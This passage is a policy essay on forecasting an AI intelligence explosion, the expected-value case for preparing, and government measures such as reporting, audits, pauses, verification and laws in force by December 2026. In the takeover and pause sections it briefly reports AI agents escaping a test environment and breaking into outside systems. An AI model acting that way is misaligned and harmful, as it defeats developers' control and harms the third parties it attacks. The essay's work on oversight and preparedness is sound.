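Other evidence suggests slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff actually give to AI. The tasks AI completes at these companies are far shorter than *AI 2027* predicted, and at OpenAI their length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in the scenario. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* agrees with the direction of the November revision but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's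 report, and that many should have changed their minds months earlier.

### Calibration

Calibration, the match between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the events happen, does not by itself make forecasts useful. Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. Anna gives every event a 50 per cent chance. Ben gives five events an 80 per cent chance, and four of them happen. He gives the other five a 20 per cent chance, and one happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help people decide which events to prepare for.

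The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Anna scores 0.25 and Ben 0.16. Rethink Priorities published a scoring of the AI milestone forecasts in AI Impacts' 2016 expert survey, in which the experts got 0.21, a little better than Anna. The author first calculated 0.19, but changed it after reconsidering whether AI had reached two of the milestones.

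A few questions cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. The forecasters Epoch AI scored gave chances of 60, 30 and 65 per cent that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in three areas during 2025, and all three rises happened. Their Brier score on these questions is 0.26, slightly worse than Anna's, but if their probabilities were right and the events independent, all three would still happen about 12 per cent of the time. It takes about 40 questions to distinguish a forecaster whose "70 per cent" events happen 70 per cent of the time from one whose "70 per cent" events happen half the time.

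Nobody can test forecasters with 40 questions about whether a singularity will happen. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 1 per cent chance in each decade and another gives it 10 per cent. A decade without a singularity favours the first forecast by only 99 to 90. At that rate, it would take about 240 years without one for the evidence to favour the first forecast by ten to one.

A good short-range record does not show that a forecaster is reliable about the distant future, because people who disagree about the distant future often agree about next year. In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo people by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge best when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. Forecasters can get some of that feedback by predicting nearer steps, such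 as next year's time horizon or the speed of research. Predicting those steps well shows that they understand current trends, but not that they know whether the trends will continue once AI systems do most of the research.

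## Whether uncertain forecasts justify preparation

No forecaster has a record long enough to show whether a singularity will happen. Governments, companies and individuals still have to decide whether and how to prepare, but they don't need a confident forecast to do so. People insure their houses even though they don't expect a fire, because the premium is small compared with the loss a fire would cause.

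### The rule and a worked example

On average, preparation pays when:

p × a × L > C

- p is the probability of the harmful event. This is not the probability of a singularity, which might go well.
- a is the share of the loss that preparation averts. A 1 per cent chance of preventing the whole loss counts the same as a sure 1 per cent reduction.
- L is the size of the loss.
- C is the cost, including whatever else the money and staff could have achieved.

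Preparation can be justified even if the possible loss falls far short of human extinction. Suppose a $10 billion programme would avert 1 per cent of a loss that has a 10 per cent probability. The expected benefit is 0.1 per cent of the loss, which exceeds the programme's cost if the loss is greater than $10 trillion. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. If a life counts as $1 million, well below the figure American regulators use, ten million deaths would also reach the $10 trillion threshold.

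The result depends heavily on p. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction in two different formats, the median answers were 5 per cent and one in 15 million. At 5 per cent, the loss would have to be at least $20 trillion to justify the programme. At one in 15 million, it would have to be at least $15 million trillion, which is more than 100,000 years of world output.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject such calculations in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They say that a sound probability comes from either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements that vary by orders of magnitude.

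They are right about the estimates, but refusing to estimate does not avoid the decision. Someone who declines to spend $10 billion to avert 1 per cent of a $100 trillion loss is acting as if the probability of that loss were below 1 per cent. This break-even probability is C/(a × L), where C is the cost of preparing, L is the loss and a is the fraction of the loss that preparing would avert. Calculating it and asking whether the evidence rules out anything higher is often more useful than estimating the probability itself. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below the break-even figure.

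### When preparation might backfire

Nobody knows what share of the loss a given programme would avert. If the share is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1 per cent, the average is 0.37 per cent, and the $10 billion programme breaks even at a loss of $27 trillion instead of $10 trillion. So a hundredfold range of uncertainty less than triples the break-even loss. It matters much more whether the programme could make things worse.

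The table keeps p at 10 per cent and the cost at $10 billion. It assumes that the programme either averts 1 per cent of the loss, adds 1 per cent to it or has no effect.

| Chance that it helps | Chance that it backfires | Average share averted | Loss at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0 | 1 per cent | $10 trillion |
| 60 per cent | 10 per cent | 0.5 per cent | $20 trillion |
| 50 per cent | 30 per cent | 0.2 per cent | $50 trillion |
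| 40 per cent | 35 per cent | 0.05 per cent | $200 trillion |
| 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 0 | Never |
| 35 per cent | 40 per cent | −0.05 per cent | Never |

In the last row, a larger loss makes the programme worse, because the expected damage grows with the stakes. High stakes therefore cannot justify a measure until someone has shown that it is more likely to help than to harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider governments limiting who has powerful AI by requiring licences or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also leave fewer companies in the market, so a flaw in one model could expose every product built on it. Promoting open models would reduce that risk, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm,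 whichever view of AI is right. Their argument is a good reason to choose measures carefully, but it isn't a reason to avoid preparing in general.

### Acting early or waiting

Some preparations take years, and they avert nothing if they are not ready in time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the chance of AGI is about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 80 per cent by 2100. If training enough specialists takes 13 years, starting in 2026 would make them ready in 2039. That would be soon enough in three-quarters of the cases in which AGI arrives by 2100. Starting in 2037 would make them ready in 2050, which would be soon enough in only half of those cases.

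A distant date for superintelligence does not by itself justify delaying preparation. Nick Bostrom argued in his book on superintelligence that keeping highly intelligent systems safe is hard enough to need research now, even if such systems are decades away. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, complained that the book's critics kept pointing to the weaknesses of current AI. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

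Waiting has value too, because later evidence may show that the money isn't needed. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real and would cause $20 trillion in losses. Spending $10 billion now to avert 1 per cent of the loss has an expected benefit of $20 billion, or $10 billion after costs. If the government could wait until it knew whether the danger was real, it would have only a 10 per cent chance of needing to spend the money. The expected cost would fall to $1 billion, and the expected net benefit would rise to $19 billion if the programme still worked as well. Waiting would be better as long as the later programme averted more than 0.55 per cent of the loss.

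That comparison makes waiting look better than it is, because real evidence rarely settles the question and may come too late, as it would in a hard takeoff. Acting early is also risky, because laws are hard to repeal and may fix categories before anyone knows what AI will be used for. Cheap steps that improve the evidence, or shorten the time needed for a larger response, avoid much of the conflict between waiting and acting early.

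Another reason for delay is that advanced AI might later solve the problem more easily than people can now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this for some problems but not all. Some challenges will arise before such help exists, some opportunities will close early, and early decisions may set precedents that are hard to change.

### If the future is unknowable

The Philosophers' Magazine published a strong version of the claim that nobody can know what follows a singularity. On this view, the world afterwards would be so radically different that no data or assumptions from the world before would carry over. The future would be "a perfect blank", and we could not even say whether great gains or annihilation was more likely. This objection challenges the usefulness of preparing, because if every action were as likely to hurt as to help, preparation would avert no harm on average.

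Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz took the more moderate position that societies can prepare without accurate predictions, by learning from experience, paying attention to the present and building resilient institutions. Bostrom replied in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that each of these relies on prediction. Past lessons help only if they will apply to future situations, and building a resilient institution requires some idea of the shocks it will face.

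Bostrom also argues that predictability is a matter of degree. Someone who can rule out even one scenario, or has grounds to call one more likely than another, can predict something about the future. He adds that the distant future is not always harder to predict than the near future. For example, it may be hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to say that she will have reached her destination after five.

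This answers the general claim that prediction is hopeless, but not the claim that a singularity in particular gives us no basis for prediction. That second claim relies mostly on defining "singularity" as a complete break with everything we know. We couldn't predict what follows such a break, but no evidence shows that superhuman AI would cause one. The same essay describes the world becoming gradually less comprehensible as the singularity approaches, which makes unpredictability a matter of degree. Measures that work before or during the transition, such as checking a system before anyone relies on it, don't require us to predict life centuries later. The objection is much stronger against anyone who claims to know how an action today will affect a civilisation of superintelligent minds.

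### Small probabilities and vast stakes

The rule sets no limit on L, so a large enough loss can make almost any action seem worthwhile. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you many times over tomorrow. If you think he has a one in a trillion chance of being honest, handing it over seems worthwhile once he promises more than a trillion times what it holds. Similar reasoning can arise when people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, perhaps over millions of years. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that calculations with infinite stakes tend to produce absurd conclusions.

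An analysis can avoid the problem by counting only people alive today. At $1 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $8,000 trillion. A $10 billion programme that removed 1 per cent of the extinction risk would break even if that risk were one in 8,000. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in 100 should therefore accept the programme, but someone who thinks it is one in 15 million should not.

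Many researchers give much higher figures. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent without a stated time limit. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, estimates 10 to 20 per cent. These estimates may be badly wrong, but they are not tiny, so the Pascal objection does not apply to people who sincerely hold them. It can still apply to a measure that has only a one-in-a-billion chance of making any difference.

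A critic can instead argue that the true probability is tiny. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the AI specialist Jerry Kaplan puts extinction by AI in the same class as aliens landing tomorrow, and says that people fear it mainly because of science fiction. But several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and none is trying to bring aliens here. The interview also covers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The incident shows that developers can lose control of real AI agents, though not that extinction is likely.

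Klainerman, a mathematician, has a better argument for a low probability. He compares self-improving AI with attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals. In seventy years, biologists have made many of the components but have never combined them into a self-sustaining system. Similarly, AI systems have improved parts of their own software, but only towards goals that people set. The comparison is a good reason not to treat progress on parts as progress on the whole. But it is less apt in one respect, because AI research already works with people involved, and the open question is how many of them AI can replace.

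### Religion and ideology

The Philosophers' Magazine also describes the singularity as a technical substitute for spiritual transcendence, with prophets who promise salvation and near-immortality. The resemblance is real, especially in Kurzweil's work. Bostrom observes that people have long projected their hopes and fears onto the future and have rarely tried to form correct beliefs about it. He takes this as a reason to separate symbolic stories from literal claims, which we can test. If people believe in a singularity because it comforts them, their confidence is poor evidence for it, but the speed at which AI completes research tasks does not depend on what they find comforting.

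In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, belief in the singularity, effective altruism, longtermism and related movements under the name "TESCREAL". They traced the movements' ideals to eugenics and argued that the movements drive the race to build AGI while the people it harms go unheard. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) contrasts two organisations' visions of the future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute portrays AI as a threat to human survival. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, wants technology to be accountable to marginalised communities, which could refuse harmful systems even when engineers can build them.

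El Louadi calls the focus on extinction an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few firms. He argues that this focus lets those firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and so escape competition and privacy rules. Klainerman reports a similar complaint from the opposite political side, where Shyam Sankar compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard. That small group claimed its insight into the future entitled it to direct everyone else.

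Some of these claims are about motives, which cannot settle what is true or what would help. If a company would warn about superintelligence whether or not the danger was real, because the warning makes its products seem powerful, then its warning is not evidence for or against the danger. Someone who thought the probability was 5 per cent before hearing the warning should still think so afterwards. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* accepts this limit, saying that the real counter-argument concerns the framing and not the probabilities. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect AI leaders of acting in their own interest but still warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

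The claim about distraction, by contrast, concerns C, the cost of preparing. If work on superintelligence takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming, C is higher than the budget shows. Critics have to show that this happens. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025, reading about extinction risk did not reduce concern about AI's immediate harms. The experiments measured public attitudes, so they can't rule out competition for research grants or lawmakers' time. Where such competition exists, the answer is to compare what the next dollar would achieve in each use.

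### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is the most useful because it addresses both the probability of sudden change and the choice of policy. They accept that AI could transform society as much as electricity did. They call it "normal" because they expect it, like electricity, to take decades to spread, however fast the underlying methods improve. Companies must first turn a new method into products, and people must then change how they work.

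The main precedent cited for slow adoption is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity brought little measurable gain in productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. Adoption is also slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in tests but missed two-thirds of real cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing repeatedly, the way a Go program learns by playing unlimited games.

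Recent events fit part of this account. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* contrasts OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts with a bank chatbot that still can't sort out a transfer of funds. But an attacker need not wait for an organisation to change its working habits. Slow adoption by banks is therefore little protection against someone who uses AI to attack them, as Kapoor and Narayanan grant in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson.

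Kapoor and Narayanan would counter misuse with resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They cite automated software that finds security flaws much faster than people can. Anyone could download it, but defenders used it to repair their own systems first. The two estimate that restricting the best AI models would delay misuse by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only that far behind. Those months might still be valuable if defenders used them well. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the American government has done little to build resilience, so how much of the loss their own policy would avert is uncertain too.

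The deeper dispute is over recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, producing systems so capable that current limits would no longer matter. *AI is not normal technology* adds that a gradual start would not prove that later effects will resemble those of past technologies. Both replies identify a real gap in the comparison with past technologies such as electricity, which could not do research to improve itself. Both still need evidence that such a loop would overcome real-world limits, such as the time a drug trial takes.

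Narayanan's position has become more conditional. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that their framework would hold even if AI improved itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) wrote that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, he denied that Anthropic's figures on Claude's share of the company's research meant an intelligence explosion was close. He expects people to remain essential for work that nobody can specify as a task. But he wrote that a fully closed loop of AI self-improvement could break human control, and that regulators should target it before they target computing power.

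The two camps therefore agree on more than one would expect from their slogans. Their joint essay, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), supports transparency, independent audits and preventing unmonitored self-improvement. They disagree mainly about how much warning there will be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that once AI is far more advanced, people will see more clearly what comes next and can prepare for it then. Waiting is a good plan if the pace of change depends on adoption, but a poor one if a software-driven intelligence explosion starts inside a single company.

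### Longer lives and enhancement

The case for urgency is much weaker for human enhancement. Embryo selection could currently add a few IQ points, human emulation is probably decades away, and gains in life expectancy are far below longevity escape velocity. According to Brundage, Bostrom considered AI a more plausible route to superintelligence than enhancing people, partly because engineers can copy a digital mind, edit it and give it more memory. Even a large improvement in embryo selection would take about twenty years to produce its first adults. Governments would have time to watch the results and change the rules, so they would lose little by waiting for more information.

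Research on ageing can still be worth funding for ordinary medical reasons. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that spending $10 billion has a 10 per cent chance of making a drug that adds a year of life available one year sooner, and that half of the people who die that year would have taken it. The expected gain is 3 million years of life at about $3,300 each, far less than health services in rich countries pay per year of life for many treatments. The estimate is only as reliable as the guess of 10 per cent, but it doesn't depend on a singularity or on escape velocity.

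The slow pace could end if AI greatly accelerated biological research. People would probably have some warning, because researchers would see AI shortening the search for treatments before those treatments passed human trials. The case for waiting doesn't apply to brain preservation, because a dying person has to decide before better evidence arrives.

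## Preparing governments and companies for rapid AI progress

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that making AI systems safe and leaving every other problem to them would not be enough. They call a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled would greatly affect the value of present and future life, and they expect many of these challenges to arrive within a few years of one another.

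If everything since 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave a problem to later AI systems if those systems will arrive before the problem does, and if waiting closes off no good options. Searching for new drugs by hand, for example, has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster. They apply the same test to the grand challenges:

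| Challenge | Example | Can it wait for superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems whose goals conflict with ours disempower people | No, because it may happen before anyone has a superintelligence they can trust |
| Destructive weapons | Engineered pathogens, or swarms of insect-sized drones | No, because they may arrive first |
| Seizure of power | A leader replaces soldiers and officials with loyal machines | No, because whoever seized power would also control later AI systems |
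| Digital minds | Companies create AI systems that may be conscious | Not entirely, because early laws may be hard to change |
| Space resources | One country claims most of the solar system's energy | Not entirely, because treaties can last for decades |
| Atom-by-atom manufacturing | Machines build almost any stable structure | Mostly, though a few specialists should study it now |

The seizure of power is the clearest case of a problem that can't be left for superintelligence to solve. Even dictators depend on supporters who can desert them, but an automated army and civil service could be built to obey every order. A small group might be able to use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country. Nobody outside the group could then use a superintelligence to restore the balance of power.

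Some solutions, such as treaties between governments, also take years. The politicians and company heads in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when it ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has barely changed in nearly 60 years.

Other solutions work only while nobody knows which country will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China could promise now that whichever gets there first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. Suppose China has a 20 per cent chance of winning and the United States has an 80 per cent chance, and that each country considers four times the resources only twice as valuable. Each should then prefer a guaranteed share of the gains equal to its chance of winning over a gamble on getting everything.

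But the shares are certain only if the winner keeps its word. On the same assumptions, China should sign if it thinks the United States is at least 31 per cent likely to keep its word, while the United States needs to be at least 47 per cent confident in China. That much trust may be hard to establish between rivals, though not between allies, and a winner would have little reason to share once it had won. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that it is very hard to make such promises credible.

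Their test also requires forecasting the order in which technologies will arrive, and they admit that nobody may yet have imagined most of the important ones. They therefore favour steps that would improve many kinds of decisions, such as letting civil servants use the AI models that the public already has. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. Such a trigger is useful only if someone outside the AI companies can tell when a company has reached it.

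### Seeing inside the companies

Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, make such visibility the first of their three priorities for governments. AI companies use their newest systems internally before selling them, so they could largely automate their research without outsiders noticing. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced research abilities for internal use. Selling access would help competitors and take up computing power the company could use for its own research.

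Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard measures to governments and independent auditors. Some would indicate a feedback loop, such as the pace of software improvement and how the research budget is divided. Others would concern control: who decides to expand an AI system's use inside the company, which important research decisions it influences, how staff supervise it, and what has gone wrong.

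Reports would be more reliable if outsiders could check them. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators could test systems before companies use them internally, or work permanently inside the companies, as the American nuclear regulator's resident inspectors already do at power plants. The strictest rules would apply only to companies at the frontier of automated research or above some threshold of ability.

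Companies' figures for AI's share of their research would be hard to compare without a common definition, because Anthropic estimates Claude's share by its own method and another company could count differently. An auditor whom the company hires and can dismiss also has a reason to be lenient. Confidentiality is easier to deal with, because an inspector can show a regulator evidence that would help competitors if published. Almost all the researchers interviewed favoured transparency measures, but they were split on whether regulators should set fixed limits.

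### Conditions and pauses

Governments also need to be able to act on what they see, so the second priority is to find ways to steer an intelligence explosion and, if necessary, hold it back. A government could require good monitoring before a company expands its automated research, or limit how much AI abilities may increase in a given period. It could also agree with data centres on procedures for pausing particular research jobs while other work on the same computers continues. Chan and colleagues also propose that companies run some tests on networks with no outside connection. In 2026, AI agents at more than one company acted outside the limits their developers had set and broke into outside computer systems.

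Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse a badly designed pause power to slow every company except a favourite. This would be harder if the law specified in advance what triggers a pause, treated every company above the threshold alike, and made each pause expire unless a court or legislature renewed it. These safeguards also have a drawback, since a court that needs six weeks to hear an appeal might be too slow.

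A pause would also delay benefits. Suppose a six-month pause delays treatments that would save a million lives a year, so 500,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 16,000. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction at several per cent might easily accept the pause. But if nobody makes the systems safer during the pause, it would only postpone the risk.

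Governments can influence what AI companies work on and how fast they go. Chan and colleagues mention prizes, tax incentives, allocations of computing power, and advance commitments to buy a product if someone invents it. These incentives could support safety research or treatments that the market neglects. They carry less risk of abuse than a pause, but they would do little to slow a company that expected much larger profits from automated research.

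### Rivals who do not slow down

A country that pauses by itself may lose its lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and its allies could build a strong lead and then use it to slow down during the most dangerous period. But leads shrink quickly when progress accelerates. A lead equal to six months of progress at today's pace would last less than three weeks against a rival progressing ten times as fast.

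MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise the possibility of starting the intelligence explosion earlier. If engineers find more of the available software improvements now, fewer will be left for AI to find in a rush later, and progress should be slower at its peak. But everyone would have less time to prepare, and the approach could fail badly if the early improvements made later ones easier to find.

An agreement between rivals would avoid the race, but each side would need to check that the other was complying. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Overlapping methods would make cheating harder because a country would have to defeat several at once. Much of the technology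 does not yet exist or has not faced serious attempts to break it.

Counting chips would not be enough, because a software-driven intelligence explosion needs no new ones. Inspectors would have to tell whether existing chips were doing automated research or, say, answering customers' questions, without learning the company's secrets. They would probably find it easier to verify that a whole data centre had stopped than that it was doing only permitted work.

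If verification fails, governments may turn to threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, and that the prospect of sabotage could deter such attempts. This deterrence requires each side to know what the other is doing and what would provoke an attack. Progress inside a data centre is much harder to see than a missile silo, so a state might attack because it wrongly believes a rival has made a breakthrough, or it might miss a real one.

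Chan and colleagues therefore want countries to say in advance whether and how they would try to deter others. They also recommend that countries share information about incidents and early warning signs. These steps are much easier than negotiating a treaty, and they would reduce the risk of misunderstanding even between countries that did not intend to slow down.

### Institutions that can keep up

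The third priority is adaptation, which governments would need even if they could slow AI down. AI does not always speed up defences as much as threats. It might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient. Software is easier to defend because AI can write a patch as fast as an attack, although organisations still have to install it.

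MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, tracking new pathogens, and installing indoor lamps that kill germs with far-ultraviolet light. These measures fit the resilience approach that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, and they would also help in an ordinary pandemic.

Governments also have to make decisions faster. Chan and colleagues propose emergency plans for mass unemployment, international instability and loss of control over AI. They also want officials to use AI safely in making policy. This requires buying suitable systems and training staff beforehand, because officials who first use AI for advice during a crisis will have little idea when to distrust it.

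Using more AI in government increases the risk of a power grab unless the systems respect legal limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI system should do if it is told to obey both the American Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Developers have to decide this before the system is in use, including how confident it must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

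Chan and colleagues recommend that governments publish key information about the AI systems they use, including the documents that set out how the systems should behave. They also recommend giving citizens and civil society access to AI good enough to detect and contest unlawful uses. This conflicts somewhat with preventing misuse, because wider access to powerful AI would include criminals. One compromise is to make general abilities widely available while restricting a few dangerous skills, such as designing pathogens, if developers can reliably separate the two.

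### From warning sign to response

In the worked example from the feedback equation, software progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, which gives a rough timetable for a response. If someone at the company recognises the warning sign after ten and a half months, the software will already be eight times as good as at the start, and the next doubling will take two months.

If the company reports every three months, the government might not hear about this for three months. If an auditor needs another month to confirm the figures, the software will be about 40 times as good as at the start by the time they are confirmed. Officials will then have about two and a half months before progress reaches ten times its original speed. Monthly reports would give them about four and a half months.

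During that time, several things would have to happen:

1. **The company reports the acceleration.** It needs a legal duty to do so, and staff need protection if they report what their employer conceals.
2. **Auditors check it.** They need access to internal records, and enough expertise to distinguish a real speedup from a change in accounting.
3. **The government limits the research.** It needs legal authority, and data centres need a tested way to stop the right jobs.
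4. **Other governments learn what is happening.** They need a trusted channel, and some way to verify that the company has slowed down.
5. **Emergency services prepare for misuse.** They need plans, supplies and trained staff already in place.

Legislatures rarely create such powers within a few months. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that two members of the American House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, on 23 July 2026. Four months later, the full text of a planned revision had not appeared. If long training runs or experiments slowed the loop, governments would have more time, about a year more in the stepped version of the example, where each generation takes three months. That might be long enough to pass an emergency law, but probably not to recruit and train the people to enforce it.

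### What war games can show

Officials can rehearse an AI crisis in a war game. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies and decide how to develop and regulate AI as it becomes more powerful. Its facilitators reported on 43 games played over four years. In these games, races between players were destabilising, and avoiding catastrophe usually depended on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity was very important because a rival could take the lead by stealing another player's technology.

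The research organisation RAND has run exercises in which players act as senior American officials. In one, a wave of cyberattacks struck the country and nobody knew who was responsible. The players' plans differed greatly depending on whether they blamed a foreign state or an AI system acting by itself. This suggests that governments would benefit from investigators who can trace an attack quickly, since retaliating against another country for something an AI system did could start a war.

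These results are weak evidence about what would really happen. The designers decide how fast AI improves, how dangerous it is and which actions are possible, so players will tend to find racing dangerous if the rules make it so. All 43 games used the same rules, so they are not independent tests of those rules. Players also know that nobody will die, and someone playing a president for an afternoon may act quite differently from a real one. Games are better at exposing gaps in a plan. If three teams of experienced officials all try to halt a data centre and none can say which law allows it, the plan has a real gap even if the game's story is unrealistic.

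### Laws in force and in preparation

By December 2026, governments had some of what such a response would need, but most of their measures addressed safety in general rather than the automation of research.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What it offers in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Power to demand information, test models and restrict their sale |
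| California's SB 53 | In force | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Would cover risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, external auditors and board reviews |
| US–China dialogue | Talks under way | A channel for warning of serious incidents |

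The EU has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. But the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the market, and it is unclear how far it covers a model that a company keeps for its own research. Withdrawing a model from the market would not stop the company from using it internally to develop better ones.

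California's law comes closer to addressing the problem because it covers internal use. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law does not specify figures for how much research AI does or how quickly it is improving, and the state cannot order a pause. Chan and colleagues find that existing mandatory rules in general either cover internal research inadequately or fail to say what companies should measure.

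The main dispute in Congress is whether a federal AI law should override state ones. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), one of its sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand, which would make the federal rules a minimum. President Trump had ordered the Justice Department in 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

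In a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. If so, regulation could entrench the largest companies. This is a good objection to laws that cover every business using AI, but a much weaker one to rules for training runs above 10^26 operations, which few small businesses could afford. However, a fixed threshold may miss dangerous models, because better software lets developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

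Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In the worked example, an intelligence explosion would begin and reach ten times its original speed in less than half that time. A single national standard would allow a faster response than 50 different ones, but only if it granted the necessary powers and Congress could update it quickly.

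Schruers's group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. The figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if it is right, it covers all state AI laws, and reporting rules for a handful of developers might account for very little of it.

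The elections of November 2026 may change what Congress does. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Democrats won majorities in both houses, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The new leaders had not decided whether to create a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

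### The White House accord

In September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

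Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed in December to each form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date. The controls are partly meant to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways".

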